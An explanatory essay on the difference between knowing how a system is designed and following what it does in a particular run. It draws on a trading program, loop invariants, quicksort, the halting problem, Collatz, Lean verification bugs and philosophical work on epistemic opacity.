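# Knowing How a System Works Without Being Able to Follow What It Does

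## Two kinds of understanding: the design and the run

A person can understand a system by knowing how it works, or by knowing what it is doing, or did, on a particular occasion. People often have one kind of understanding without the other. The programmer who wrote a trading program knows the rule it uses to set prices, but may not know which prices it has sent to the exchange in the past minute. A chemist can write down how methane and oxygen turn into carbon dioxide and water, but cannot say where any one molecule in a burner has gone. The difference matters when people must rely on, explain or answer for a process that they cannot follow step by step. Much of the writing on it comes from philosophers of science who study computer simulations and machine learning. Some people think that knowing the design is enough for most purposes, while others insist that one must be able to follow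 the run. Others hold that laws about the whole make it unnecessary to track the parts, and some would trust a system with a good record even if they understood little of its design or its run.

Theoretical transparency is understanding the rules, mechanism or design by which a system works. Practical transparency is being able to follow what the system does in an actual run, live or afterwards. A run is one execution of a system with particular inputs, hardware and surroundings, and a trace is a record of the steps the system took during a run.

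Computer scientists who study secrecy have a notation that makes the difference exact. In *A General Language-Based Framework for Specifying and Verifying Notions of Opacity* (2021), R stands for the set of all the runs that a system can produce, and an "observation map" Θ: R → O assigns to each run what an onlooker gets to see of it. To know the design is to know something about R, namely which runs belong to it and which inputs lead to which run. To follow a run is to know which member of R has actually occurred. For that the onlooker has only Θ(r), the visible side of the run r, and several different runs may look the same from outside. (In that field "opacity" has a narrower meaning: an intruder's inability to tell a system's secret runs from the rest.)

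### Neighbouring terms

The terms "theoretical transparency" and "practical transparency" are not standard in this sense. Writers on AI more often call a system opaque "in principle" or "in practice", as Wood and Rebera (2026) do in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They call a system opaque in principle if nobody could understand it, and opaque in practice if people can't understand it with limited time and training. This distinction is independent of the one between design and run. A design can be opaque in practice if it fills ten million lines of code. A clerk at an exchange can easily follow a run without knowing the design, by reading the orders of a firm whose software he has never seen.

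*Unknowing Algorithms*, by the media scholars Johannes Paßmann and Asher Boersma, already uses "practical transparency" for something else: skill in handling a black box that nobody opens. They borrow an example from Susan Leigh Star, Geoffrey Bowker and Laura Neumann, in which a driver turns the key and drives off without "the foggiest notion of how internal combustion works". The car is transparent to the driver because he need not think about the engine. The skill includes a sense of where a device is unreliable. In one case they describe, two researchers had used the network-drawing program Gephi to map Twitter data. The researchers would vouch for a distance of 20 centimetres between two points on the map, but did not dare to say anything about a distance of two centimetres. This skill is useful, and a good trader probably has it with his own tools. But the driver does not follow what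 happens in the cylinders or know any rule by which they work, so he has neither theoretical nor practical transparency as this report uses the terms.

### A market-making program

A small example shows what we can learn from each kind of understanding. A market maker is a trader who offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. The program below does this for one company's shares.

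```
1  mid = (best price others bid + best price others ask) / 2
2  centre = mid - 0.01 * (stock / 100)
3  buy_price = centre - 0.02;  sell_price = centre + 0.02
4  offer to buy 100 at buy_price and to sell 100 at sell_price
5  after any trade or market move, update stock and go to line 1
```

The mid-price lies halfway between the highest price that other buyers offer and the lowest that other sellers ask. With no shares in stock, the program quotes two cents either side of it. For every 100 shares in stock, both quotes move down by one cent. That makes the program a less attractive buyer and a more attractive seller, so its stock tends to shrink again. With m for the mid-price and q for the number of shares held, the rule is:

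buying price = m − 0.0001q − 0.02

selling price = m − 0.0001q + 0.02

Here are four moments of an invented run, in dollars.

| Time | Mid-price | Stock | Buying price | Selling price | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:03:15 | 50.00 | 0 | 49.98 | 50.02 | Bought 100 at 49.98 |
| 10:03:16 | 50.00 | 100 | 49.97 | 50.01 | Bought 100 at 49.97 |
| 10:03:17 | 49.98 | 200 | 49.94 | 49.98 | Sold 100 at 49.98 |
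| 10:03:18 | 49.98 | 100 | 49.95 | 49.99 | No trade |

Anyone who has read the five lines can work out, without the table, what the program would do if the price fell. If the mid-price dropped by ten cents and the stock stayed at 100, both quotes would drop by ten cents, to 49.85 and 49.89. Other traders are eager to sell in a falling market, so the stock would probably grow and push the quotes lower. At 400 shares, they would be 49.82 and 49.86. The reader can also see that no line limits the stock, but can't tell how many shares the program would end up with, because that depends on who else is selling and how much.

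The five lines allow any pair of prices four cents apart, so on their own they are little help in working out what the program did at 10:03:17. The trace shows that it held 200 shares, quoted 49.94 and 49.98, and sold 100 shares at the higher price. Someone who had lost the list of quotes could recalculate them from the rule, but only with a record of the mid-prices and trades, which is already part of a trace and can't be derived from the rule.

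Someone has to look at the program to find out what it is doing now. The log stops at 10:03:18, and working out the program's current action from the design requires the current mid-price and stock, which the reader does not have.

### Predicting, watching and reconstructing

"Following" a program can mean predicting a run before it happens, watching it live, or reconstructing it afterwards. People shift between these meanings, even though the three tasks require quite different things.

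To predict what a system will do, a person needs its design, its inputs and enough time to finish the calculation before the machine does. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model "simulatable" if a human can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The philosopher Kathleen Creel discusses this standard in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). A single quote from the market-making program meets it because the quote takes only a few additions and one multiplication. Tomorrow's session fails it, and even someone with unlimited patience could not calculate the session tonight, because the other traders have not yet sent their orders.

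To follow a run as it happens, a person needs access to the system and must be able to keep up with it. Reconstructing the run afterwards requires a trace and time. Creel argues that transparency need not come in real time. Even a simple calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow live, but a programmer can still understand it straight afterwards from the code and the logs. Practical transparency therefore includes reconstruction as well as live watching. Predicting a single run requires knowing both the system's design and that run's inputs.

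Whether a late understanding is useful depends on what one wants it for. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), observed that machines are "theoretically subject to human criticism" but work so fast that the criticism may take effect only long after it is relevant. He wanted human understanding of machines to develop in step with them. The blog Weird Things, in *do trading algorithms create a shadow market?* (2012), similarly complained that people have a decent grasp of what high-frequency trading programs do, but the programs trade too fast for anyone to step in. The post offers little support for the claim that people have this grasp, but its position is coherent, and it matches that of a person who has theoretical transparency but cannot watch the run.

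Human psychology may also make the design easier to grasp than the run. Edsger Dijkstra (1968), in *A Case against the GO TO Statement*, wrote that people are good at mastering static relations and rather poor at picturing processes that unfold in time. The text of a program is static, while its run is such a process. He therefore advised programmers to make the place in the text correspond as simply as possible to the stage of the process. This helps a reader relate the two, but it does not make the process any shorter.

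### How long a run can be

The table shows one event per second. A busy trading system handles far more, if every new quote, cancellation, trade and change in the market counts as an event. At 5,000 events a second, the trace of one 6.5-hour trading session would hold 117 million events. A person who read one event every second, day and night, would need about 3.7 years to read them all, or a little over sixteen years at eight hours a day and 250 working days a year.

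A reader could skip some of this. According to *How Algorithmic Trading Undermines Efficiency in Capital Markets* (2015), traders in 2012 sent out more than 31 quotes for every completed trade, compared with fewer than two in 2000. If the trace contained only quotes and trades, in the 2012 proportion, about 3.7 million of its 117 million events would be trades, and reading them at one a second would take six weeks. But a reader who looked only at trades would miss nearly everything the program did, because its job is to send quotes.

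A reader can still look up a single moment in a long trace, but at this rate the one second at 10:03:17 contains 5,000 events, which would take 83 minutes to read. A slower machine would not help, because the obstacle is the size of the run and has little to do with its speed. Creel makes this point with computer-aided proofs. Someone could print the thousands of cases that such a proof has solved and check them line by line, but for some long or complex programs the checking would take longer than a human lifetime. For someone watching the system live, however, the whole difficulty is speed. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, and in that time the system in the example goes through another 1,000 events.

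### Creel's three forms

Creel offers a finer division than design and run, with three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn its inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing how the program actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and input data it used.

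For the market maker, functional transparency means knowing that it quotes either side of a centre price that falls as its stock grows. Structural transparency would include knowing how line 5 updates the stock when a sale and a purchase arrive together, which the short version above leaves open. Both fall under theoretical transparency. Run transparency falls under practical transparency, and it requires more than a list of outputs. Suppose the data feed was running late at 10:03:17, and the program received a mid-price of 50.00 when the market had already moved to 49.98. It would have quoted 49.96 and 50.00, two cents too high on each side, even though the rule is sound and the code is correct. An investigator could not tell what went wrong from a log of the quotes alone, and would also need to know what the program received and when.

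Creel holds that a person can have any one of the three without the others. Someone who claims to "understand" a system may therefore understand its algorithm but not its code.

### Transparent to whom?

Whether an object is transparent or opaque depends on who is observing it. *Perspectives-Observer-Transparency* (2024), a review of research on digital models of human beings, attributes this idea to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Paul Humphreys, who brought the term "epistemic opacity" into philosophy, defines its essential form relative to a particular agent at a particular time, as quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026). *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls opacity "perspectival" when it arises only for some users of an algorithm.

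Knowing a system's design can let an observer learn more about its run from the same evidence. Suppose that at 10:03:17 two outside traders recognise the market maker's quotes of 49.94 and 49.98 and know that the mid-price is 49.98. One of them has read the program's five lines. She sees that the centre of the quotes is two cents below the mid-price and concludes that the program is holding about 200 shares. The number is approximate because a holding of 160 shares would give the same quotes if the program rounds its prices to the cent. The other trader, who has not read the program, learns only the two prices.

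Inside a firm, the knowledge may be divided among several people, or nobody may have it. The programmer knows the rule, the operator sees the screen, and the exchange keeps a log that perhaps neither of them has. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1976 chapter on "incomprehensible programs" is discussed in a Eurozine essay, pointed out that teams build large systems over many years and that most of the original programmers have left by the time the system is in use. Anyone who says "we understand how it works" should therefore specify who "we" are. Creel sets aside the opacity that comes from secrecy or lack of training and asks what stays opaque to skilled people with full access. That is the harder philosophical problem, but the ordinary kinds of ignorance may well matter more in a court or a trading room.

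### Seven uses of understanding

People want to understand systems for different purposes, and an understanding that serves one may be useless for another. Most of the dispute concerns seven purposes.

| Use | In the case of the market-making program |
|---|---|
| Predicting usual behaviour | Expecting both quotes to fall as the stock grows |
| Predicting one run | Stating tonight which quotes it will send tomorrow at 10:03:17 |
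| Ruling an outcome out | Being sure that it never offers to buy at a higher price than it asks when selling |
| Accepting an output | Relying on 49.98 as the correct selling price at that moment |
| Explaining a past event | Saying why it sold 100 shares at 49.98 |
| Intervening in time | Switching it off before its stock reaches 10,000 shares |
| Holding someone responsible | Deciding whether its author, its operator or the firm should answer for a loss |

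Several of these need both kinds of understanding. To explain the sale at 49.98, one needs the trace to find the mid-price and the stock of 200, and the rule to see why those two numbers led to that price. A bystander with only the trace could report that the sale took place, while the rule alone would let the author say only that such a sale was possible. To intervene, an operator needs to observe the program live and know what the switch does. If the switch only stops the program from quoting, the firm still holds the shares it has accumulated, in a market that is still falling.

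Responsibility differs from the other six, which depend only on what a person knows or can find out. Whether someone is to blame for a loss also depends on what that person should have known, and an author who never looked at a trace may have no good answer to that question.

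## The case for design knowledge: what can be established without watching a run

Anyone who reads line 3 of the market-making program can see that its selling price is always four cents above its buying price. The program therefore never offers to buy for more than it offers to sell for, whatever the market does and however long the session lasts. Someone who watched it trade for a year could not be as sure, because the next quote might be the exception. Design knowledge is attractive mainly because a design covers every run, while an observer sees only some of them. The strongest form of this argument is that knowing a system's design is enough to know the system.

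### Kroll: software has a purpose

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no software system is wholly beyond understanding. Somebody decided to build it, set its requirements and judged it fit for use. That person had reasons for the judgement, which others can ask to see. If a lender claims that nobody can understand its credit-scoring program, the lender is either withholding its reasons or never had adequate ones. Kroll calls using inadequate technology malpractice.

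He borrows a distinction from logic, where one can define a collection by a rule ("the positive even numbers below ten") or by a list (2, 4, 6, 8). Intensional understanding of a system corresponds to the rule and covers the system's goals, requirements and mechanism. Extensional understanding corresponds to the list and comes from measuring inputs and outputs. Intensional understanding is a little wider than theoretical transparency, because it includes the designers' reasons for choosing one mechanism over another. A reader of the market-making program knows that its quotes fall by one cent for every 100 shares. Kroll would also want to know who chose one cent, what else they considered and how they checked that it was enough.

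Well-run projects leave documents that answer such questions. Engineers write down requirements, colleagues review the design, and the tests show what the program ought to do in particular cases. In aviation and other dangerous fields, developers also write an "assurance case", a written argument meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Designers often start from properties that must always hold. For example, if a pilot's control must always move a certain surface of the aircraft, they may give that surface several actuators so that it still moves when one fails.

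Kroll thinks all this is worth more than an explanation of each thing a system does. An explanation can sound plausible even when the output is wrong, and people already tend to believe a machine's answers.

Kroll's argument works well as a demand on builders. Aircraft software shows that people can make complex systems whose important properties outsiders can check. The argument is weaker as a description of the systems people use. Kroll concedes that firms often apply learning methods to data without first settling what the results should capture, and that understanding such a system may then take experiments and new data. In that case there is no good rationale to look up, and calling the practice malpractice assigns blame without helping anyone understand the system.

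One of Kroll's own examples shows a further gap. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reviewed COMPAS, a program whose risk scores inform bail decisions in the United States, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll points out that this disparity follows mathematically because the designers required a given score to mean the same risk for everyone and arrest rates differed between the groups.

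For example, suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, police re-arrest 60 per cent of those with a high score and 20 per cent of those with a low one. If they re-arrest 500 people in the first group and 400 in the second, then 750 people in the first group and 500 in the second must have high scores. Of the 500 people in the first group whom police did not re-arrest, 300 (60 per cent) had a high score. In the second group, 200 out of 600 (33 per cent) did.

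Anyone who knew the requirement and the arrest rates could have done this calculation before the program scored a single person. But according to Kroll, nobody noticed the problem until the audit. People can know a design and still miss what follows from it, which is one reason Kroll wants people to measure systems as well.

### Elhage: digging through the layers

Kroll considers the inner mechanism of a program a distraction from the purposes people have for it. The software engineer Nelson Elhage likes to read the mechanism. In *Computers can be understood*, a post on his blog Made of Bugs, he argues that a determined person can answer almost any question about a computer, because computers rest on mostly deterministic foundations and each layer of software follows from the rules of the layer beneath it. Elhage grants that no one person understands every layer of a modern web application,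 from the transistors to the scripts on the page. He claims only that a person can understand all of the layers in outline, and any one of them as deeply as they need to.

He also believes that most systems have a core logic that is much smaller than the list of everything they do. For years he memorised which ways of quoting text worked in bash, a program for typing commands. Then he learned from the manual the order in which bash processes a command line, and the separate tricks began to make sense. The market-making program is an extreme case, in which five lines of code produced a trace of 117 million events.

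Design knowledge of this kind lets an engineer infer a lot from a very small piece of trace. Elhage describes reasoning backwards from a crash: a field is empty, only three places in the code ever set it, and only two of those could have set it to nothing. Engineers at Oracle told him that they aimed to find the cause of every crash in the core of the Solaris operating system from a single crash report, though he does not give their success rate. They had also built elaborate tools for recording crashes, so they relied on good records as well as their knowledge of the code.

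Saying that a system "can be understood" means that somebody could find out how it works, given enough time. Elhage acknowledges how much time and effort this can take. He once tried to set up a simple web service on Amazon's cloud by understanding every component first, when he could probably have copied a tutorial in half an hour. He gave up with thirty pages of documentation open and a service that returned only errors. A week after the first post, he published a follow-up on Made of Bugs listing systems for which detailed understanding had been impossible or not worth the trouble.

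In a passage from *Computer Power and Human Reason* that the blogger Natalie quotes, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that being able to program something does not mean understanding it "to its ultimate depth". Similarly, people who give change use arithmetic all day, but few of them know its axioms.

### How a proof covers every run

A reader can tell from one line of code that the market maker sells at a higher price than it buys. Most properties depend on many steps, so a reader needs an argument to establish them. In *How can we reason about software?*, Xavier Leroy (2021) traces this kind of argument back to papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Its basic tool is the invariant, a statement about a program that provably holds at a given point in every run.

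The loop below splits a large order into lots of at most 100 shares. The order is a whole number, zero or more.

```
1  left = order;  sent = 0
2  while left > 0:
3      lot = the smaller of left and 100
4      send an order for lot shares to the exchange
5      left = left - lot
6      sent = sent + lot
```

For an order of 250 shares, the run looks like this.

| Arrival at line 2 | left | sent | left + sent |
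|---|---|---|---|
| First | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Second | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Third | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Fourth | 0 | 250 | 250 |

The last column suggests that left + sent = order and left is not negative whenever the program reaches line 2. The proof of this invariant is by induction, which means showing that the invariant holds the first time and that each pass through the loop preserves it.

On the first arrival, `left` equals the order and `sent` is zero, so the statement holds. If it holds on some arrival and the program goes through the loop again, line 5 subtracts the size of the lot from `left` and line 6 adds the same number to `sent`, so their sum does not change. The lot is never larger than `left`, so `left` can't fall below zero. The statement therefore holds on the next arrival and on every one after that.

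When the loop ends, left is no longer above zero. The invariant rules out a negative value, so left must be zero and sent must equal the order. The loop must end because each pass subtracts at least one share from left.

The proof takes a few lines and covers orders of any size, whereas testing every order from zero to a million would cover only those million and one cases. It also shows that the invariant is false between lines 5 and 6, because the program has reduced `left` but not yet increased `sent`. If the machine crashed at that point, the two numbers would not add up to the order.

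The proof covers every run because it leaves out whatever differs between runs, such as the prices, the times and the other traders. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled wanting this kind of generality. He hoped for axioms strong enough to let programmers write correct programs, yet weak enough for very different machines to satisfy them.

In formal verification, a computer checks a proof of this kind against a precise specification. This used to be too expensive for most purposes. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, lists uses in flight control, pacemakers and railway signalling. But it also quotes a 1995 article saying that the developers of CICS, a famous example, applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system.

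AI may be changing this. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a process for proving that cryptographic code already in use is correct, with AI systems doing part of the proving. The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Someone can rely on such a proof without having followed the proof or a run of the program, but they have to understand the statement that Lean checked, and trust Lean.

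### Quicksort and its rare bad case

Quicksort is a common method for putting a list in order. The simplest version takes the first item, compares every other item with it, and puts the smaller ones on one side and the larger ones on the other. Then it does the same to each side until nothing remains to sort.

The number of comparisons this takes depends on the order of the items. If the list is already sorted, the first item is the smallest, so all the others land on the same side. For a million items, the first pass makes 999,999 comparisons, the second 999,998, and so on. The total is n(n − 1)/2, or about 500 billion.

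The average number of comparisons over all possible orders is far lower. Quicksort compares two items only if it picks one of them before any item that falls between them in the sorted list. If the sorted list has k items from one to the other, counting both, the chance of a comparison is 2/k. Adding these chances for all pairs gives roughly 2n ln n, or about 28 million comparisons for a million items. The exact sum is about 25 million. A computer that makes 100 million comparisons a second would need about a quarter of a second for an average list and nearly an hour and a half for the worst.

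Random tests will almost never find quicksort's worst case, which occurs only if every item it picks to split a group is the smallest or largest in that group. For a list of 20 items, about one ordering in 4.6 trillion meets this condition. For a million items, the fraction is one in a number with more than five million digits.

A commenter gave this example in *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, a 2013 forum thread about the MIRI post. The tester tries 1,000 large random lists, gets good times for all of them and releases the program. An attacker then takes the program apart, works out which list would be slowest and sends it. The attacker hasn't watched a run either, but has read the design more carefully than the tester did.

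Another participant called the example unfair because a serious tester would not use only random lists. That objection holds for the simple version, since a sorted list is one of the first things a good tester tries. It is weaker for versions that pick their items more cleverly, because their bad lists have no obvious pattern and a tester would be unlikely to find one without studying the code.

The same participant argued that reading source code can do harm, because comments and variable names suggest what each part is for, and reviewers then stop testing whether it does anything else. Reviewers can certainly make this mistake, but checking tools and proofs do not rely on comments.

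Someone who knows the design can also see how to fix the problem. If quicksort picks its items at random, no list is bad in itself, so an attacker who knows the code but not the random choices cannot construct a bad one. The average of roughly 28 million comparisons then holds for every list. Because the choices are random, though, nobody can say beforehand how many comparisons a particular run will take.

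### What no method can decide for all programs

No tool can read every possible program and correctly report what it will do. Turing's work of 1936 led to a proof that this is impossible even for the simple question of whether a program will ever stop, known as the halting problem.

Suppose someone had written a program called HALTS that takes the text of any program and an input for it, and always reports correctly whether the program would eventually stop on that input. Anyone could then write a second program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of a program and does the following.

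```
1  ask HALTS whether that program stops when its input is its own text
2  if the answer is yes, loop for ever
3  if the answer is no, stop
```

CONTRARY can be given its own text as input. If HALTS predicts that CONTRARY will stop, CONTRARY loops forever. If HALTS predicts that CONTRARY will loop forever, CONTRARY stops. HALTS is wrong either way, so no program can do what HALTS was supposed to do.

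Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what programs compute. If some programs have a particular property in their behaviour and others lack it, no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

For example, no tool can always tell whether a program will ever order a negative number of shares. If such a tool existed, one could use it to find out whether any program P stops, by writing a new program that first runs P in isolation and then orders minus one share. The new program places that order exactly when P stops, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This argument doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

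Neither theorem shows that any particular program is impossible to analyze. The order-splitting loop, for example, was proved to stop in one sentence. Kroll acknowledges that there are mathematical limits on what anyone can find out about software, but replies that designers can build systems that avoid them. Programmers can use only loops that clearly count down to an end, and a checking tool can reject any program whose behavior it can't determine. The tool will also reject some harmless programs, but that is reasonable when the software runs a pacemaker.

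Real computers have limited memory, so their runs must either stop or repeat themselves, and a patient observer could tell which. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so the wait could be too long to be practical.

### Collatz: a known rule with no known shortcut

The theorems concern all programs at once, but a puzzle that the mathematician Lothar Collatz posed in 1937 shows how hard even one very short program can be to analyze. The program starts with a whole number above zero. It halves the number if it is even, or multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1.

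| Start | Steps to reach 1 | Highest number on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10 | 40 |
| 27 | 111 | 9,232 |
| 28 | 18 | 52 |

A child can learn the rule in a minute, and it has no hidden parts, random choices or outside inputs. Yet you can't tell by looking at 27 that it will take 111 steps to reach 1. Scientific American's *The Simplest Math Problem Could Be Unsolvable* explains that every number anyone has tried ends at 1, but nobody has proved that all numbers do. The conjecture was still open in autumn 2026, according to ProofAtlas, a site for computer-checked mathematics. The site lists a manuscript, still under review, which claims that a fixed share of numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. For 27 that limit would be about 34 steps, so 27 is not one of them.

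No method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. This theorem does not settle whether the Collatz conjecture, a single statement about one program, is true and provable, true and unprovable, or false. ACM Ubiquity's *The Collatz Mystery* confuses the two questions when it asks whether the problem is "even computable" and suggests that mathematicians should give up if it isn't.

Stephen Wolfram generalized from cases like this in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method of predicting its behavior takes much less work than running it. He holds that such processes are common, even among those with very simple rules. If he is right, a person could know everything about a design and still have to go through the whole run to learn the outcome.

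Computer scientists have proved part of this, namely that some problems need a certain minimum of work whatever method one uses. But for the simple rules that make Wolfram's claim striking, the evidence is usually that nobody has found a shortcut, and sometimes people haven't looked in the right place. How simple a rule looks is also a poor guide to how hard it is to predict. If the Collatz rule is changed so that odd numbers go to x + 1 instead of 3x + 1, it looks much the same, but any odd number above 1 now becomes smaller after two steps, so every sequence must reach 1.

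Even a process without shortcuts can have properties that are easy to prove. Tripling a number and adding one never gives a multiple of three, and neither does halving a number that isn't already a multiple of three. So a Collatz sequence contains no multiples of three after its first odd number. People can know this even about a sequence with a billion steps that nobody has calculated. Irreducibility, where it exists, prevents people from predicting the exact course of a run, but they can still rule out some outcomes.

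### What a proof takes for granted

The proof about the order-splitting loop concerns a number called "sent". If the connection to the exchange fails without warning at line 4, the program keeps counting, so "sent" still equals the order at the end and the theorem remains true, even though the exchange has received nothing.

A program's surroundings can also undermine a safety limit. Suppose the market maker's designer wants its stock never to exceed 1,000 shares, and lets the program offer to buy only while it holds 900 or fewer. Each purchase adds at most 100, so the limit holds if only one offer to buy is open at a time. But if the exchange fills an old offer before the cancellation arrives, and then fills the new one as well, a stock of 900 can become 1,100. To prove that a limit holds, the designer has to find out how the exchange behaves and include that in the proof.

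In a 1993 passage that MIRI quotes, the computer scientist John Fox wrote that a proof can only be as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions of use. He added that every system is open to some degree, because nobody can list everything that might happen around it.

A test from April 2026 shows how much a proof can achieve and where it stops. Ten AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, and had proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing gives back the original. (On its own, this would also be true of a program that compressed nothing and returned its input unchanged, so the choice of theorems matters.)

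*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break the program by having an AI agent feed it malformed files. The tester first removed the theorems so that the agent would not assume there was nothing to find. After about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the proved code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere.

The first fault was in the code that reads ZIP file headers, about which nobody had proved anything. The header of a 156-byte file could give the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program would ask for that much memory and crash. The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside n + 24 bytes. If n was the largest number the machine could represent, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program then tried to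 read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes. Lean's developers confirmed and fixed the runtime fault, as Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.1* (2026) records.

Three months later, the checker itself turned out to have a flaw. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July 2026, and Lean accepted it. The disproof exploited a mistake in the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks every proof. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which, as Openwall (2026) points out, one can prove anything. The developers had a fix an hour after his report.

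An honest proof about a compression program does not become doubtful because somebody has found a way to forge proofs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* reports that the false proof required deliberate trickery and that anyone who examined it could tell it cheated, but predicts that a subtler fake will get past reviewers within a year. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) recommends also running proofs through a separately written checker, which did not share this bug but had recently had one of its own. The certainty of an honest proof still depends on a checker, a runtime and a machine, any of which can fail.

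### A hundred thousand readable rules

The 2013 MIRI post described a view of AI that it presented as common at the time. On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and being able to inspect it allows further checks. Programs made of explicit logical rules were easier to inspect than those that learned from data, and trained neural networks were among the hardest. A program of 200 logical rules may be more transparent than a statistical network of 200 nodes, but the post questioned whether the same would be true of 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes.

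A person who spent ten seconds on each rule could read 100,000 rules in about 35 working days. But rules interact, and checking all of the roughly five billion pairs at one second each would take 158 years without a break. A reader could understand each rule perfectly and still not know what the rules would do together.

Invariants partly solve this problem. For example, to show that the rules never lead to a negative price, it is enough to show that the starting price is not negative and that no single rule can make it negative. That takes 100,000 separate checks, but a computer can do most of them, and nobody has to consider pairs of rules. One commenter on the forum had something like this in mind when he equated transparency with being able to write valid proofs of how a system behaves.

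So reading 100,000 rules can help answer some questions about a system but not others. Much depends on whether the rules have the kind of small core logic that Elhage looks for. If the designers built them around a few properties that every rule preserves, a newcomer can learn those properties in an afternoon, but there may be no such properties if the rules accumulated over twenty years as people patched one problem after another.

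### Which uses the design supports

Of the seven uses of understanding, ruling out an outcome is the one design knowledge serves best. Watching runs can't rule out an outcome unless the system has so few possible runs that someone can watch them all.

Design knowledge is also good for predicting usual behaviour, as long as one knows what inputs are usual. If a firm mostly sorts lists that are already in order, simple quicksort will usually show its worst-case performance. To predict a single run, a person also needs the inputs to that run, and with a rule like Collatz's must do all the work the machine would do.

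A sound pricing rule still gives a wrong price when the data feed is late, so whether the design justifies accepting an output depends on what data the program received. Explaining a past event also requires some record of it, though an engineer who knows the code well may need only one crash report.

Design knowledge can make some interventions unnecessary. If a designer builds in a sound limit on the stock, an operator does not need to notice that the stock has reached 10,000 shares. But design knowledge does not let anyone intervene in time, because it does not include what the program is doing now.

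Knowing a program's design helps us judge responsibility, because it lets us determine what the programmer could have worked out in advance. Someone who writes a quicksort program could have found the inputs that make it slow by working through the algorithm on paper, so it is a weak excuse that those inputs never came up in testing.

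## The case for following the run: errors that the design does not show

A proof about a program holds for every run in which the machine carries out the instructions correctly. The design does not show whether the machine did so on a particular day. Stray radiation may have changed a number in memory, or a price feed may have been late. Some philosophers and many engineers therefore think that people who rely on a system need to be able to find out what it did, as well as how it works.

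### Humphreys: too many steps for anyone to check

Much of the philosophical debate starts from two definitions in Humphreys (2008), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the things that bear on whether the result deserves belief. These elements vary from case to case. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if that person cannot know all the relevant elements, given the kind of being they are.

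The first kind of opacity can be removed. For example, an operator who doesn't know which mid-price the market-making program received at 10:03:17 can look it up in the log. Humphreys thinks that most computer simulations have the second kind, which is permanent. A processor that performs a billion simple operations a second performs 3.6 trillion in an hour, and a person checking one every second would need about 114,000 years to check them all.

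Each operation may be as easy as adding two digits, but the result can depend on all of them. Suppose each step has a one-in-a-trillion chance of going wrong, independently of the others. Any single step would almost certainly be right, but the chance that all 3.6 trillion steps were right would be less than 3 per cent.

Humphreys dismisses the reply that people could do the checking "in principle". A check that takes 114,000 years cannot justify anyone's belief today, just as a weather model that took a million years to run could not produce a forecast in time.

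Taken literally, his definition makes a process opaque to anyone who lacks even one relevant fact, so it treats the operator who missed one price the same as a stranger who knows nothing. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues for treating opacity as a matter of degree, and *Opacity thought through* measures it by how hard it is for humans to know and understand why the outcomes arise. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that what counts as relevant depends on what the person wants from the process. All three tie opacity to the people involved. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, holds that some opacity does not come from anyone's limitations. A fact that the machine never recorded may be an example, since no amount of skill would recover it.

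### Creel: why a good record does not satisfy scientists

In a 2004 book, Humphreys advised scientists to stop insisting on transparency where they cannot have it, and to improve their models by trial and error, treating the link between model and solution as a black box. Reliabilists similarly say that a reliable process can justify trust without insight into its steps.

Creel rejects this advice. She accepts that a record of success counts for something, but points out that scientists still ask for more. At the Large Hadron Collider, software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register each second. When a group of physicists considered letting neural networks make the choice, some colleagues called the change "a nightmare" because they could not check why the software threw a collision away.

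She thinks these physicists are right to want an explanation, and that transparency also helps people detect artefacts. An artefact is a result or behaviour that the system's designers did not want, caused by a problem in the system. Scientists often have no independent way to verify a simulation's results, so a record of success may be hard to establish.

Her clearest example is a telescope that hangs from a balloon and measures faint radiation left over from the early universe. At that height, cosmic rays strike the electronics and flip bits, the zeros and ones in which a computer stores numbers. If a trading program stored 49.98 dollars as 4,998 cents and the bit worth 64 flipped, the price would become 50.62 dollars. Nobody could find this error by reading the algorithm or the code, because both are correct. The balloon teams use circuits that detect and repair such flips.

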